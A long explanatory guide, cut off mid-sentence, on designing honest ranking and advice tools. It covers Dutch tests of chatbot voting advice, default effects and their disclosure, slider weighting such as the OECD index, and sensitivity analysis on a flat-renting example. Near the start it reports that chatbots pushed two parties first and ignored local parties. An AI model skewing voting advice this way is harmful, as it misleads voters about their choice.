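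In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. If the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, any two of the roughly fifteen parties would have come first in about 13% of cases. Other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

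Advice can differ from an established quiz's without being wrong, since StemWijzer and Kieskompas gave most of their shared users different advice in 2006. The exact matches are much stronger evidence, because a method that can't recommend a party to someone who shares all its positions fails at the task, whichever formula or set of statements one prefers. The models are now more than a year old, so the percentages may not describe current assistants. The authority also tested direct advice, whereas a quiz written by an assistant at least has statements and positions that a user can check.

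Before the Dutch municipal elections of 2026, local media reported on several AI-built quizzes that misled voters, according to *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a Ministerie van BZK briefing note for the interior minister. Some listed parties that didn't exist, a factual error that anyone can check. Some asked about subjects outside the council's powers, which is a failure in choosing statements, because an answer about national defence can't help anyone choose a councillor. The maker of keus.nl, the quiz that attracted most of the coverage, took it offline and called it an interesting experiment with too many flaws.

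The authority published its second test in March 2026. It warned that chatbots were ignoring local parties, according to a headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a company blog post, names ChatGPT and Claude among these chatbots. Local parties probably have short manifestos and little press coverage, so a model would have much less material on them than on national parties. The EU's AI Act treats systems deployed to influence how people vote as high risk, as the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

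### What quiz makers do, and what an assistant can copy

Established quiz makers start with many possible questions and have many people review them. For the 2019 Swiss election, Smartvote collected more than 1,500 proposed questions from parties, the media and the public. Its staff narrowed the proposals to 75, and academics and selected users then checked the draft. The Flemish builders tested their statements on students, then tested the shortlist on a sample of citizens before making the final choice. According to Walgrave and colleagues, builders usually look for statements that matter politically, together cover many subjects, and separate the parties from one another.

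Parties often review the statements too, and some builders let them veto a statement or negotiate its wording. This catches misleading descriptions, but it also lets a party remove a question on which its position is unpopular. Smartvote doesn't let candidates change their answers once the quiz is public, though in 2023 it allowed 17 candidates to correct clear errors.

Publishing the formula lets outsiders find problems that the builders missed. Berdoz and colleagues could reproduce Smartvote's results because they had its formula and data, and Smartvote's operators are now considering some of the changes they proposed. One is to replace squared distances. Another is to let voters mark issues as deal-breakers. The quiz would then rank candidates first by how many deal-breakers they violate, so no voter would get an empty list. These changes still need testing, and the researchers warn that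 they could have unintended effects.

How much of this an assistant can copy depends on the subject of the quiz.

| Safeguard | Headphones | Careers | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the formula and the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove duplicates and statements that separate nothing | Yes | Yes | Partly: correlations need real voters' answers |
| Confirm where each option stands | Mostly, from specifications and tests | Partly: jobs with the same title differ | Only with sources or replies from the parties |
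| Get reviews from people with opposing interests | Seldom necessary | Useful: people who do the jobs | Necessary |

The assistant can do the checks in the first two rows on its own. It can list the options that gain from each answer, which would reveal that three headphone questions all favour noise cancelling. It can delete a statement such as "I want a job that I enjoy", because nearly everyone agrees with it and it fits every career. It can phrase some proposals as changes and others as keeping things as they are, so that a tendency to say yes doesn't favour one option. It can also shuffle the statements. On Smartvote, about 96% of voters answered the questions at the start and about 87% answered those at the end, so a fixed order gives the early subjects slightly more influence.

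The Dutch test suggests another check, which takes seconds. The assistant fills in the quiz with each option's own positions and confirms that that option comes first. With a distance formula, a failure means a mistake in the data or two options with identical positions on the quiz's statements. If a language model does the matching, the check is essential, because four chatbots failed a version of it for several parties.

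Confirming the positions is harder. Battery life and weight are on a specification sheet, but a career quiz might score nurses low on control over their hours, when that control varies between a hospital ward and a school. The assistant can turn the uncertain trait into a question for the user to ask an employer, such as "How far ahead do staff here know their shifts?", and should leave the trait out of the score until the user has an answer.

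For a political quiz, an assistant can't replace the parties' own answers or a panel whose members would object to one another's wording. Asking several copies of a model to play the different sides doesn't fix this, because the copies share the same gaps in knowledge. If established quizzes cover the election, the assistant should send the user to those first, ideally to two of them, and help explain why the results differ. Where no quiz exists, as in many local elections, it can draft a short list of questions about matters the council controls for the user to send to every candidate on the ballot. It can then put the replies side by side, with a link to each source and a blank for anyone who hasn't replied.

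## Setting defaults and laying out the tool

Sliders can reduce the problem of hidden weights, because a user who dislikes the assistant's weights can change them and see the ranking update at once. But this protects only the users who move the sliders, and a large body of research suggests that many won't.

### Why people keep a default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults, and *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reviews the evidence for each. One reason is that deciding where to set a slider takes thought, even though moving it takes only a second, and keeping the default lets people avoid a hard decision.

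People also read a default as a recommendation. An assistant may set three sliders at one third each because it knows nothing about the user, but the user may think it considers this a sensible balance for a renter.

Finally, the default becomes the point of comparison for everything else. With equal weights, flat C is at the top of the table, so the user asks what they would lose by giving it up. Switching to flat A means losing 25 square metres and 15 minutes each way to save 150 a month. A user who started from flat A would see the 150 a month as the loss. People generally give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They also tend to look first for reasons to keep what they have, and the reasons they think of first influence them most.

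The remedy depends on which reason matters most. Making the sliders easier to use would reduce the effort, and a note saying "I chose these weights without knowing your priorities" would remove the recommendation. Neither would do much about the point of comparison.

### How strong the effect is

Across 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total, the average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. For a yes-or-no choice, a d of 0.68 means roughly that 63% of people end up with an option when they have to opt out of it, compared with 37% when they have to opt in.

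The effect of defaults varies widely around the average. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, a review by Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), reports that 17% of default studies showed no effect and 3.5% showed the opposite of the intended one. For example, fewer people came for a colonoscopy when the clinic had sent them an appointment than when they had to book their own. When researchers ran one default experiment on 11 pools of participants, the effect ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

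Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how well nudges work in general. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates such averages. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the true average would be 0.31 if this publication bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial.

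Two teams reanalysed the data and disagreed. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, put the corrected average at 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

*Meaningless Means #1* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2022) objected that averaging such different studies is meaningless, with or without a correction. The largest effect in the data, d = 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when they got bigger portions. One of the study's authors says it involved no nudge.

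Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a blog post from September 2026, traces the near-zero averages to an assumption that the true effects spread symmetrically around their mean. Because 91% of the observed effects are positive, that assumption implies a large number of unpublished negative ones. The same data would also fit if most nudges did little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The post estimates that the positive effects average 0.37 after correction. That figure doesn't show whether nudges work on average, because an average of positive effects is always positive. If true effects spread symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive half would still average 0.24.

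Defaults fare better in this dispute than most nudges. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues exempt them from their scepticism. Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided for nudges that change the structure of a decision, a category that includes defaults. Their corrected estimate for the category is 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports on a newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, in which this category had the largest average, 0.40, though it was not reliably larger than the others.

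The figure of 0.68 is therefore probably too high, but a designer should still expect a default to matter. Most of these studies used pre-ticked boxes, not sliders in a ranking tool, so the size of the effect on weights is unknown.

### Telling people about a default

An honest assistant would mention that it chose the starting weights. In experiments, such warnings mostly haven't weakened defaults. Many people expect them to, including the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that these techniques "work best in the dark".

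Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, asked 758 people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. It covered five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Some participants got a form with the boxes for prolonging life already ticked, and the others got one with the boxes for comfort ticked. Some learned about the ticked boxes before filling in the form, and some only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows the average share of answers that favoured comfort.

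| What participants knew | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warned before the first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told after the first form, then answered the blank one | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default still had an effect with the warning, although the gap was more than two fifths smaller. By the stage shown in the last row, nobody had to untick anything and participants knew that others had received the opposite default, so effort and implied recommendation can explain little of the remaining 11 points. Either the first form had changed how participants thought about the treatments, or they were repeating the answers they had just given. Similarly, if an assistant discloses its weights after showing a ranking and asks the user to start again, the first ranking may still influence the user's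 answers.

The default did not change firm preferences. On the first form, 78% to 82% of participants chose comfort as their general goal of care, whichever default they had. A renter's limits on rent or pets are probably just as firm.

Steffel and colleagues ran seven experiments, including one with a setting close to the flat tool. In that one, they asked 779 people to imagine renting a flat with 14 optional amenities, each adding 2 to 10 dollars to the monthly rent. People kept 8.8 amenities on average when the rent included them by default and added 4.5 when it didn't. Telling people beforehand how the default was meant to influence them did not change this gap.

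The participants had noticed the explanation. After reading it, they chose fewer luxury amenities under both defaults and rated how the landlord presented the choice as slightly fairer. In another experiment, the landlord admitted to wanting a tax break, and the default still influenced choices. The researchers pooled most of their experiments and found a default effect of d = 1.29 with disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

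Larger collections of studies found similar results. *'Fear of the Light'?*, by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, combined 19 publications covering 20,988 participants and found almost no difference in effect between disclosed and undisclosed nudges (0.04 on a scale like Cohen's d). Of the 114 effects, 103 came from defaults. The same team's 2025 update, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, covered 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour more than undisclosed ones.

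That surprising result disappeared when the team kept only the studies that had a group with no nudge. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether disclosure strengthened the nudge or the disclosure message persuaded people by itself. Paunov and colleagues, who ran several of the experiments in which disclosure increased compliance, tested one of their messages without the default. Michaelsen (2024) reports in *Transparency and nudging* that the message alone had a somewhat larger effect than the default alone, and that the two together had the largest effect.

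Michaelsen gives further reasons for caution. In many of these experiments, the default was to do the researchers a favour, such as answering extra questions without pay. One disclosure stated that by complying "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives", which is more a request for help than a warning. The participants often came from online panels, where researchers approve their work and payment. Outside such panels, people might resist the default more.

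Many participants also missed the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple question about it. In two others, about a third noticed a preselected option without help, and a disclosure raised that share only to almost 60%. The experiments therefore give much better evidence about the effect of displaying a warning than about the effect of understanding it. The effect of displaying it is more relevant in practice for an assistant, since users also skip notes above a table.

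Among the default experiments with real stakes, Michaelsen found one in which disclosure reduced the effect. Gråd and colleagues had made donating part of a 50-cent bonus to charity the default, and the share who donated fell from 62% to 50% when participants learned about the nudge. With so many experiments, one result like this could be chance, but it could also mean that people push back when the default costs them money. Few of the other studies asked people to give up much.

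A sentence such as "I set the three weights equal" is worth including because it is true and the user has a right to know it. It also passes Anthropic's check for manipulation, described earlier. Disclosure can make the tool honest, but if the user reads the sentence and leaves the sliders alone, the weights are still the assistant's choice.

The wording of the disclosure also matters. An assistant that says "I used balanced weights that suit most renters" is recommending the default as well as disclosing it. Saying "I set the weights equal because you haven't told me your priorities" gives the user less reason to trust the weights.

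### Writing down reasons first

Steffel and colleagues found a way to weaken the effect of a default. Before choosing amenities, some participants wrote a short note on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each one. For them, the default changed the number of amenities by 2.4, compared with 4.4 for people who had only read a disclosure.

The group that wrote notes had about 281 people and the other had about 401, so some participants may have quit rather than write 14 notes, leaving more careful people in the first group. The next experiment largely removes this worry because everyone in it wrote notes, half of them before choosing and half afterwards. The default changed the number of amenities by 2.0 for those who wrote first and by 3.5 for those who wrote afterwards. Those who wrote first also gave a more even mix of reasons.

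The default's effect was just as strong when the researchers made people wait at least 60 seconds and consider their preferences. A pop-up reading "Are you sure about these weights?" would probably be just as ineffective.

An assistant can ask for such reasons before it shows any totals: "Flat A is 150 a month cheaper than flat C, which is 25 square metres larger and 15 minutes closer to work. Why might you prefer A, and why might you prefer C?" The user then considers both flats before a total puts either one ahead. Nobody seems to have tested this with weights, and even in the amenities experiments about half of the default effect remained.

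### Eleven sliders that start at 5

The OECD's Better Life Index is a public website that ranks countries by well-being, using weights that visitors set themselves. It covers eleven topics, including health, housing and income. Since an update in 2025, according to the OECD, every slider starts at 5 on a scale from 0 ("not important") to 10 ("very important"). The site converts the ratings into weights:

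weight of a topic = rating of the topic / sum of all eleven ratings

A visitor who changes nothing gives each topic a weight of 5/55, or 9.1%. If the visitor moves health to 10 and leaves the rest alone, health gets 10/60, or 16.7%. Someone who has just called health "very important" might be surprised that the other topics still make up five sixths of the total. If the other sliders had started at 1, moving health to 10 would have given it 10/20, or 50%.

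A starting position therefore affects even the people who use the sliders. Suppose the flat tool has the same design, and a user moves the rent slider to 10 and leaves the other two where they started. If those started at 5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and flat C beats flat A by 0.63 to 0.50. If they started at 1, rent gets 83% of the weight, and A beats C by 0.83 to 0.54.

The ratings also matter only relative to one another, so a visitor who raises all eleven to 10 gets the ranking they started with. Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018), in *What matters the most to people?*, warn that users may not realise this. An assistant can avoid both problems by showing the resulting weights next to the sliders as the visitor moves them or, better, the implied value of a minute of commuting.

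Some of the index's weights have no slider. Each topic contains one to three indicators with equal weights. Work and job quality, for example, averages the employment rate, the gender wage gap and the share of people who work long hours. A visitor who cares only about long hours can't give that indicator more weight than the other two.

By December 2017, the site had received more than eight million visits, and about 130,000 users had shared their ratings with the OECD. Balestra and colleagues analysed these responses, which used an older scale from 0 to 5. On average, these users departed from equal weights, giving the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction and education, and the least to civic engagement.

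The data can't show how many visitors changed nothing. Visitors shared fewer than two responses for every 100 visits. The other visits could have come from people who never touched a slider, who moved the sliders but didn't share the result, or who were returning. The people who shared were probably the most interested, and the site could not tell whether the same person had responded twice. Even a count of responses that rated all eleven topics equally would be ambiguous, because some of those users may have considered the topics and found them equally important.

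A developer could test how much a default affects users' final settings by starting the rent weight at 0.6 for a random half of users and at 0.2 for the other half. If the final averages were 0.5 and 0.3, half of the initial difference would remain, and only the default could have caused it.

The responses also give a reason not to set the default according to who the user seems to be. Balestra and colleagues analysed 27,242 responses from 2014 and tried to predict people's weights from their gender, age and region and from living conditions in their country. Together, these explained only 1 to 2% of the variation. Men, for instance, gave income only 0.6 percentage points more weight than women did. An assistant that guessed a user's weights from their age and gender would miss most of how that user's priorities differ from other people's.

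### Four ways to start

An assistant can build a ranking tool that starts without any weights, so that no default influences the user. The tool then lists each flat's rent, commute and area, and calculates totals only after the user has set every slider. The drawback is that the user has to do all the work before seeing any totals, and some will give up or drag the sliders at random. The assistant also has to make sure that the sliders start blank. If they start at 0, a user who moves only rent gets a ranking by rent alone. For three flats, a plain table with no scores may be all the user needs.

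A second design has users make a choice before they see a result, for example by answering the question about flats A and C or the swing-weighting questions described earlier. This design has the best experimental support, though the evidence concerns only amenities. Answering takes a minute or two, and the unequal group sizes in the amenities experiment suggest that some people would rather leave than answer. The assistant also decides which comparison to ask about, so a question about rent and space draws attention away from commuting.

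The tool can also offer several sets of weights with names:

| Preset | Rent | Commute | Area | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight budget | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A, with 0.60 |
| Short commute | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | B, with 0.72 |
| Room to spread out | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | C, with 0.80 |

Choosing a named preset takes one click, and the three winners make it obvious that the ranking depends on priorities. But users can't tell from a name what trade-off they are accepting. "Short commute" values a minute at 35 a month, more than most people who choose it would agree to pay. If the assistant also adds a preset called "balanced", many users will choose it because it sounds reasonable, which in effect makes equal weights the default again. The assistant should leave all the presets unselected at first and show the price of a minute beside each.

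The last design keeps a preset and gives the reason for it. The user gets a ranking straight away, and the assistant only has to add one sentence, but the disclosure experiments suggest that this design protects the user least. The assistant can strengthen it a little by adding a reason to change the weights: "Equal weights treat a minute of commuting as worth 10 a month. If you can read on the train, that may be too much." This is based on the finding that a more even mix of reasons weakens defaults, but people in those experiments came up with the reasons themselves, and reading someone else's may have less effect.

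Which of these designs to use depends on the stakes. A preset with a reason is enough for ranking headphones, which the buyer can return. For the three flats, one question before the totals is worth the minute it takes, and the assistant can put the plain table above it so that the user has something to look at. A hiring rubric needs questions first anyway, and the assistant can use one of them to ask why experience might matter more than the test and why it might matter less. Once a ranking exists, changing the weights looks like taking the job away from the applicant at the top.

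### Order, grouping and colour

Layout can influence a user as a default can, although there is less evidence about it. Disclosure may not help here either. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which a shop listed products in order of carbon footprint, and telling shoppers about the order did not change its influence on their choices. An assistant can keep the flats in the order the user pasted them until the user has set some weights, since sorting by rent would already favour flat A.

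Grouping options can also affect what people choose. In a study that Simmons and colleagues discuss, 750 people chose dinner from an imaginary menu, and fewer picked a vegetarian dish when those dishes had their own section. That section also came last, but a later experiment that varied the order found an effect in the same direction. A heading such as "budget options" above flat A might put off users who would have liked it in an ordinary list.

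There is almost no evidence on the effect of colour. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives an average effect of d = 0.81 for changing an option's appearance, but that average comes from only two results and has a confidence interval from −5.84 to 7.47. It is still sensible not to colour the top row green, because green usually means "good" and the row is first only under weights the user may not have chosen.

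A tool that shows only the winner hides how close the other options came and what the user would give up by choosing the winner. Showing the full list is better, but users still tend to favour the option ranked first. The British quiz that Germann and colleagues tested showed every party on a bar chart, and people still moved towards the one at the top.

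## Testing how far the result depends on the choices

Before it hands over the tool, an assistant can use a sensitivity analysis to find the choices that could change the result most. These deserve most of the user's attention. For a tool that compares three flats, a short script runs the analysis in under a second.

The script should measure the changes in the ranking that could affect the user's decision. Someone renting one flat needs to know whether first place changes, while an employer with five interview slots needs to know whether the top five change. Changes elsewhere in the order can be a distraction. In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) ranked 30 universities on eight criteria with equal weights, then drew two million other sets of weights. Of these sets, 69% kept the same five universities in the top five, though only ten sets reproduced the whole order.

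### Changing one weight at a time

The simplest test moves one weight until the winner changes:

1. Save the current weights and the winner.
2. Set one weight to 0, then 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
3. At each step, multiply the other weights by a common factor so that all the weights still add up to 1.
4. Recalculate the totals and record where the winner changes.
5. Restore the saved weights and move on to the next criterion.

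Starting from equal weights, flat A overtakes C when the rent weight passes 0.60, and flat B overtakes C when the commuting weight passes 0.57. Raising the area weight only helps C, and lowering it leaves C first until the weight reaches zero, when the three flats tie, as described earlier. An error of 0.2 in any one weight would therefore leave C first.

These thresholds depend on step 3. A moves into first place at a rent weight of 0.56 if the extra weight comes only from area, but never does if it comes only from commuting. Changing one weight at a time can also miss combinations that change the winner. C stays first with a rent weight of 0.56 or an area weight of 0.10 if the other two weights are equal. But weights of 0.56 for rent, 0.34 for commuting and 0.10 for area put A ahead by a score of 0.56 to 0.55.

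With three flats, a little algebra covers every combination. A's total is just the rent weight, because A scores 1 for rent and 0 for everything else. C's total is half the rent weight plus half the commute weight plus the whole area weight. So A beats C when:

rent weight > commute weight + 2 × area weight

In the same way, B beats C when:

commute weight > rent weight + 1.6 × area weight

C wins whenever neither condition holds. These conditions are exact, but few users could say whether they meet them.

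### Drawing thousands of sets of weights

Longer lists produce too many conditions to read, so analysts draw weights at random and count how often each option wins. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (*SMAA*, 1998) designed the best-known version, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, for groups that can't or won't state their weights. It reverses the usual procedure by finding what someone would have to value for each option to come first.

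Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, gives a method of drawing the weights that a script can follow:

1. For three criteria, draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. For n criteria, draw n − 1.
2. Put 0 before them and 1 after them. The gaps between neighbouring numbers are the weights, so 0.2 and 0.7 give weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.
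3. Calculate the totals and add one to the winner's count.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times and divide each count by the number of draws.

Tervonen calculates that 9,604 draws put each share within one percentage point of its true value, with 95% confidence, however many criteria there are. The script can also average the weights under which each flat wins. These averages, called central weights, describe the priorities of a typical person who would rank that flat first.

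| Flat | Share of wins | Average rent weight | Average commute weight | Average area weight | Value of a minute at those weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 2 a month |
| B | 19% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 42 a month |
| C | 64% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 9 a month |

A typical supporter of B would pay about 60 an hour to avoid commuting, so many of the weights that give B its 19% would suit very few renters.

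The full method also allows for uncertain facts. If C's commute could take anything from 30 to 45 minutes, the script draws a commuting time along with each set of weights. It then reports each option's confidence factor, which is the chance that the option wins at its own central weights given the uncertainty in the facts. A low confidence factor means the user should check the facts before thinking harder about priorities.

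For the user, the assistant can turn all this into two sentences without any weights:

"Flat C comes first for most priorities. A is better if you would rather save 150 a month than have C's 15-minute shorter commute and 25 extra square metres. B is better if you would pay 150 a month more than for C, and give up 20 square metres, to shorten the commute by 15 minutes."

The second sentence restates the two conditions exactly, using the differences between the flats. It also lets the user find the winner under any weights by answering two yes-or-no questions, as long as the additive model fits.

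### Why "equally likely" is a choice

The 64% figure is based on the assumption that every combination of weights adding up to 1 is equally likely. Nobody has shown that renters' priorities are spread like that, and other assumptions give different shares.

| How the script draws the weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination adding up to 1 is equally likely | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Three independent random numbers, each divided by their sum | 8% | 10% | 81% |
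| Every direction in space is equally likely | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| As in the first row, but commuting must outweigh rent, and rent must outweigh area | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| A minute is worth 2 to 15 a month, and a square metre 2 to 10 | 6% | 2% | 92% |

The second row is the shortcut a programmer would probably try first. It seldom produces lopsided weights, so an all-rounder like C benefits. Chen and Jagadish use the method in the third row, which treats a set of weights as an arrow and picks its direction at random. All three methods sound neutral, but C's share ranges from 64% to 81% across them.

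In the fourth row, the user has said only that they would most like the shorter commute, then the lower rent, then the extra space. That ranking alone is enough to make B the most frequent winner instead of C. An assistant that knew the ranking and still reported 64% for C would be misleading the user.

Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2024), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, also object to treating all weights as equally probable. They ask the user to compare a few options, find weights that fit the answers, and give more probability to weights close to those. They tested this in simulations. A cruder version is easy to script. If the user prefers flat A to flat B, the script discards every set of weights that ranks B above A. C then wins in 60% of the remaining draws and A in 40%.

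The range of prices in the last row is also an assumption, but the user can judge it. Someone who would pay 20 a month to save a minute can see that the range doesn't include their figure.

### Sixteen possible winners, three likely ones

Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD's "Better life index"*, applied this kind of test to the Better Life Index, whose sliders then ran from 0 to 5. The OECD had told visitors, "YOU decide for yourself," and the researchers examined how much visitors' slider settings could change the results.

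They first searched for the weights that would favour each of the 34 countries most. Sixteen countries could come first under some set of weights. Twelve of the other 18 could not, because each scored lower than some other country on all eleven criteria. The site accepted only whole-number weights, which cut the number of possible winners to ten. Under this limit, Japan and Korea, which could come first with finer weights, could rank no higher than 12th and 13th.

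The researchers then drew more than 430 million sets of weights. Canada came first in 47% of them, Australia in 39%, Sweden in 10% and other countries in the remaining 4%. Of the 528 pairs of countries, 262 kept the same order under every set of weights, and in 59% of pairs one country led in more than 99.9% of draws. Only 33 pairs were close, with each country ahead in 40 to 60% of draws.

Kasparian and Rolland conclude that the sliders barely affect the index's ranking. This is convincing for visitors with fairly even priorities, but they used the shortcut in the second row of the table, which is even less likely to produce lopsided weights when there are eleven criteria. Only about one draw in 800 gives any topic more than 30% of the total weight. A visitor who set health to 5 and everything else to 1 would give health 33%, so the draws hardly represent that visitor.

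The fixed order isn't necessarily a flaw. If one country does better than another on nearly everything, sensible weights shouldn't reverse their order. But a visitor who adjusts the sliders should know that the OECD settled most of the order when it chose the indicators and scales.

### Changing the structure as well

A test that varies only the weights treats everything else in the tool as correct. The third method varies the criteria, the scales and the combining rule too:

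1. For each of these choices, list the versions that this user might accept.
2. Build the tool once for every combination of versions.
3. Draw 10,000 sets of weights for each build and count the winners.
4. Compare the builds to see which choice moves the shares most.

Two lists of criteria, two sets of scales and two combining rules make eight builds and 80,000 rankings, which a script can still produce quickly. The table shows the results for the flats when the script draws the weights as in the first row of the earlier table. The percentages are rounded.

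| Version of the tool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Three commuting criteria instead of one | 4% | 59% | 37% |
| Light as a fourth criterion, with C a dark basement | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| All commutes over 30 minutes score zero | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Fixed end points, scores added | 19% | 21% | 60% |
| The same end points, scores multiplied | 11% | 14% | 75% |

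The fixed end points are those from the earlier comparison of adding and multiplying, with rents from 1,300 to 800.

Changing the list of criteria has the largest effect and is the only change here that makes another flat the most frequent winner. The combining rule matters less than one might expect, and multiplying strengthens C. For this user, the assistant should therefore focus its questions on what is missing from the list and whether any criteria overlap. It can mention the combining rule in one line.

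The flat D example showed that comparisons between builds with different scales need some care. Tervonen warns that adding an option can also shift the shares. Adding D, for example, cuts A's share from 17% to 3%. Drawing prices instead of weights avoids this problem on straight scales.

Tervonen describes a case with the same problem of overlapping criteria. Analysts compared ten lift systems for a planned office building on six criteria. Four of these measured waiting and journey times, so random weights would have given speed two thirds of the total weight on average. The analysts required cost and floor space to have weights of at least 0.1 each, which lowered speed's average share to 53%. The test then eliminated half of the systems and left four good candidates. The analysts recommended one of these as a compromise.

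### Adjusting weights until the favourite wins

Some tools let users adjust the weights themselves. *LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) presents a table in which the width of each column represents its weight. When a user drags a column wider, the ranking updates immediately, and items that rise turn green while those that fall turn red. The user can also save a copy of the ranking and compare it with later versions. Eight researchers and students tried the tool after about 25 minutes of introduction and practice, and they generally completed the test tasks quickly. The study didn't test whether they made better decisions.

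An example in the same paper shows how people can use such a tool to get the answer they want. A man whose doctor has warned him about his blood sugar ranks breakfast cereals by fibre, protein, sugar, fat and sodium. He doesn't like any of the top 20, so he gradually lowers the weight on sugar until a cereal he likes appears. Gratzl and colleagues present this as a normal use of the tool, but his blood sugar matters as much as before, and the criterion missing from his list was taste. An assistant that notices a user repeatedly lowering one weight could ask, "What do you like about the one you're hoping to see?" It could then add taste as a criterion, or remove the cereals he would never eat, without lowering the weight on sugar.

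People choosing for themselves are entitled to overrule the tool, and they can learn something from seeing which weights would make their favourite win. *WeightLifter* (Pajer, Streit and colleagues, 2016) presents a display for this that handles up to ten criteria. It shows which weights rank a chosen option high and filters out options that don't rank high enough under any plausible weights. Users said it made them more aware of the uncertainty in their decisions, though this wasn't tested in a controlled study. In the flats example, a user who hopes B will win would learn that it costs 150 more a month and is 20 square metres smaller, but saves 15 minutes. If they are happy with that trade, B is the right flat for them.

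Adjusting the weights does more harm when the options are people. Chen and Jagadish give an example in which one applicant scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, and another scores 99 and 89. The first leads as long as aptitude gets less than 75% of the weight. An employer who raises that weight from 60% to 80% after reading the names has picked the second applicant by hand, but the spreadsheet makes the choice look like a calculation. The assistant should get the employer to set the weights before any applicant has a score, and the tool should keep the original version and record a reason for every later change.

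Offering only whole-number weights, as the OECD did, makes manipulation harder but also stops honest users from stating their priorities precisely. Checking the result afterwards is more promising. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018) suggest in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* that if very few of the possible weights produce a published ranking, its makers may have "cherry-picked" the weights. In their example, a ranking of computer science departments puts Cornell 11th, and only 0.3% of the possible weights produce that exact order. The most common order, produced by 2% of the weights, puts Cornell 10th.

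That 0.3% is weak evidence of cherry-picking. The weights can produce 336 different orders, so the average order also gets 0.3%. The same caution applies to a finding in *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019) that FIFA's ranking was not among the 100 most stable. A fairer test for Cornell would count how many reasonable weights put it in the top ten, however the other departments are ordered. Asudeh and colleagues let the maker of a ranking define what is reasonable. For example, aptitude might count twice as much as experience, give or take 20%. An employer could write down such a range before scoring anyone.

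### Percentages that users misread

"C: 64%" means that C wins under 64% of the weights that the script drew. A user may instead think that C has a 64% chance of being the right flat, or that it is a 64% match. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, a guide from a European project on the benefits and risks of medicines, describes results in this form as simple to interpret. That may be true for drug assessors, but is doubtful for someone looking for a flat.

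The assistant can use the percentages to decide what to write without showing them to the user. If one option wins under every plausible weight, the assistant can say so. If two options share nearly all the wins, it can name both and ask a question that would decide between them. For the flats, a user who would pay 150 a month for C's extra space and shorter commute can rule out A, which leaves B and C. Most people will find one such question easier than a chart of ranges.

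### Stable results from a bad list

Counting the same thing several times can make a tool look reliable. If the assistant split the commute into eight criteria instead of three, flat B would win under 95% of the weights. An assistant that ran only the second test would then accurately tell the user that B comes first under almost any weights.

Chen and Jagadish point out that a very stable ranking isn't necessarily the right one for the purpose. Kasparian and Rolland likewise limit their conclusion to people who accept the index's criteria, and they give reasons not to accept them. The environment score used only one measure of air pollution, and Mexico scored 0 for leisure because its people had about two hours less leisure a week than people in the best countries.

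Testing the structure catches some of these problems, but a script can't add light to the list if neither the user nor the assistant has thought of it. So the assistant should also ask about the winner: "What would make you hesitate if you had to sign for flat C today?" A user who has seen the photographs will probably mention the basement, and the assistant can then add light and run the tests again.

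## Telling the user, and the people who are scored, what was chosen

Once the tests have identified the choices that could change the winner, the assistant has to tell the user about them. The easiest disclaimer to add, a line such as "Weights are subjective and may not reflect your preferences," is true of every ranking tool, so the user learns nothing about this one and can't act on it.

### Five parts of a useful note

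For the original tool, with three sliders at one third, a better note would be:

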